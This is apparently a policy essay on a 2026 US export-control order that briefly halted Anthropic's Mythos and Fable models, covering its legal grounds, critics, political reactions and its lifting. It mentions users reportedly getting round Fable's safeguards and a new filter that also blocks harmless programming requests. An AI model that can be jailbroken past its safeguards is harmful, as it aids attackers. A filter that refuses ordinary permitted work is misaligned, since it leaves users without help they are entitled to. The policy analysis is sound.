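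Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about those services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for users in every country, whatever the use.

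Critics also doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question gets back an answer, and the weights stay on the server. BIS itself had said in its opinions on cloud computing that the export rules did not cover remote access. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the authority to regulate it.

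Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a way of taking the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the version that a computer runs does not, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. Distillation also takes a lot of work. BIS avoided the problem in its November rule on rented chips by controlling hardware shipments.

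Critics also objected to the procedure. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. This was a light process for shutting down a product with users around the world, given that a licence application for a single shipment of chips can go to three other departments.

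### How the two groups reacted

Many safety advocates wanted the government to have the power it used in this order, and the order forced them to decide how much they cared about the way that power was used. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* that the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations. But he thought it had to follow clear rules that applied to every company, and that this decision did not. Anthropic took much the same position.

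The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, was more sympathetic to the order. Its newsletter *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and argued that the government had a national security reason to step in if users could easily get round Fable's safeguards. The newsletter focused more than Carson, who was judging this particular decision, on what the government might do next. It suggested that a government willing to block a model over hacking might one day prohibit fully automated AI research, which many safety advocates would welcome.

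The order posed a different problem for people who favour strict controls on China, because it kept the models from Britain and Canada as well as China. Divyansh Kaushik, a national security analyst, joked that China couldn't distil leading American models if there weren't any. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue. But he did not want the response to hurt American companies, allies or the people defending important networks.

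The clearest support came from inside the administration or close to it, and some of it had little to do with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The two had clashed earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, so it was understandable to suspect revenge, but nobody has shown that this was the motive.

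The administration's position on chips made the order harder to explain. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the order baffling, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He couldn't see why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep American models from its closest allies. Most hawks and safety advocates would have restricted the chips first. ChinaTalk joked that the administration had "caught the AI safety bug" after mocking Biden's AI rules.

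In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, uses the case to criticise both sides of the older argument about exports. He says that hawks underestimate how much strict controls encourage foreign alternatives, and that their opponents ignore how much technology leaks to China when America sells it everywhere. He concludes that the United States should mostly focus on developing technology faster. That suits people who see AI as a race, but it is close to the opposite of what most safety advocates want.

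### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

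Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company got its product back by adding this filter, which also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests and so makes the product somewhat less useful. Anthropic believed other models could already do what the filter was meant to stop.

The shutdown may have hurt defenders more than the spies Lutnick was worried about. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In Commey's model, withholding an AI model gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. They can be faster because a foreign intelligence service can steal or distil a model, while a small software team usually has to wait. Commey starts by assuming, without measurements, average waits of about 1.05 years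 for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so neither group had long to find a substitute.

The effect on foreign customers could last longer. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that customers in Europe and Asia will look for suppliers that Washington can't switch off, and that Chinese open-weight models are the obvious choice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep such models as a hedge, but warn that the models carry their own political risks. If many customers follow this advice, American companies will lose sales. More of the world's AI will also run on models whose safeguards anyone can remove, which neither alliance wants.

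Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily before releasing a model. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about jailbreaks and more joint research. It also offered to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry, which is the only one of these commitments that might cover how a company guards its weights.
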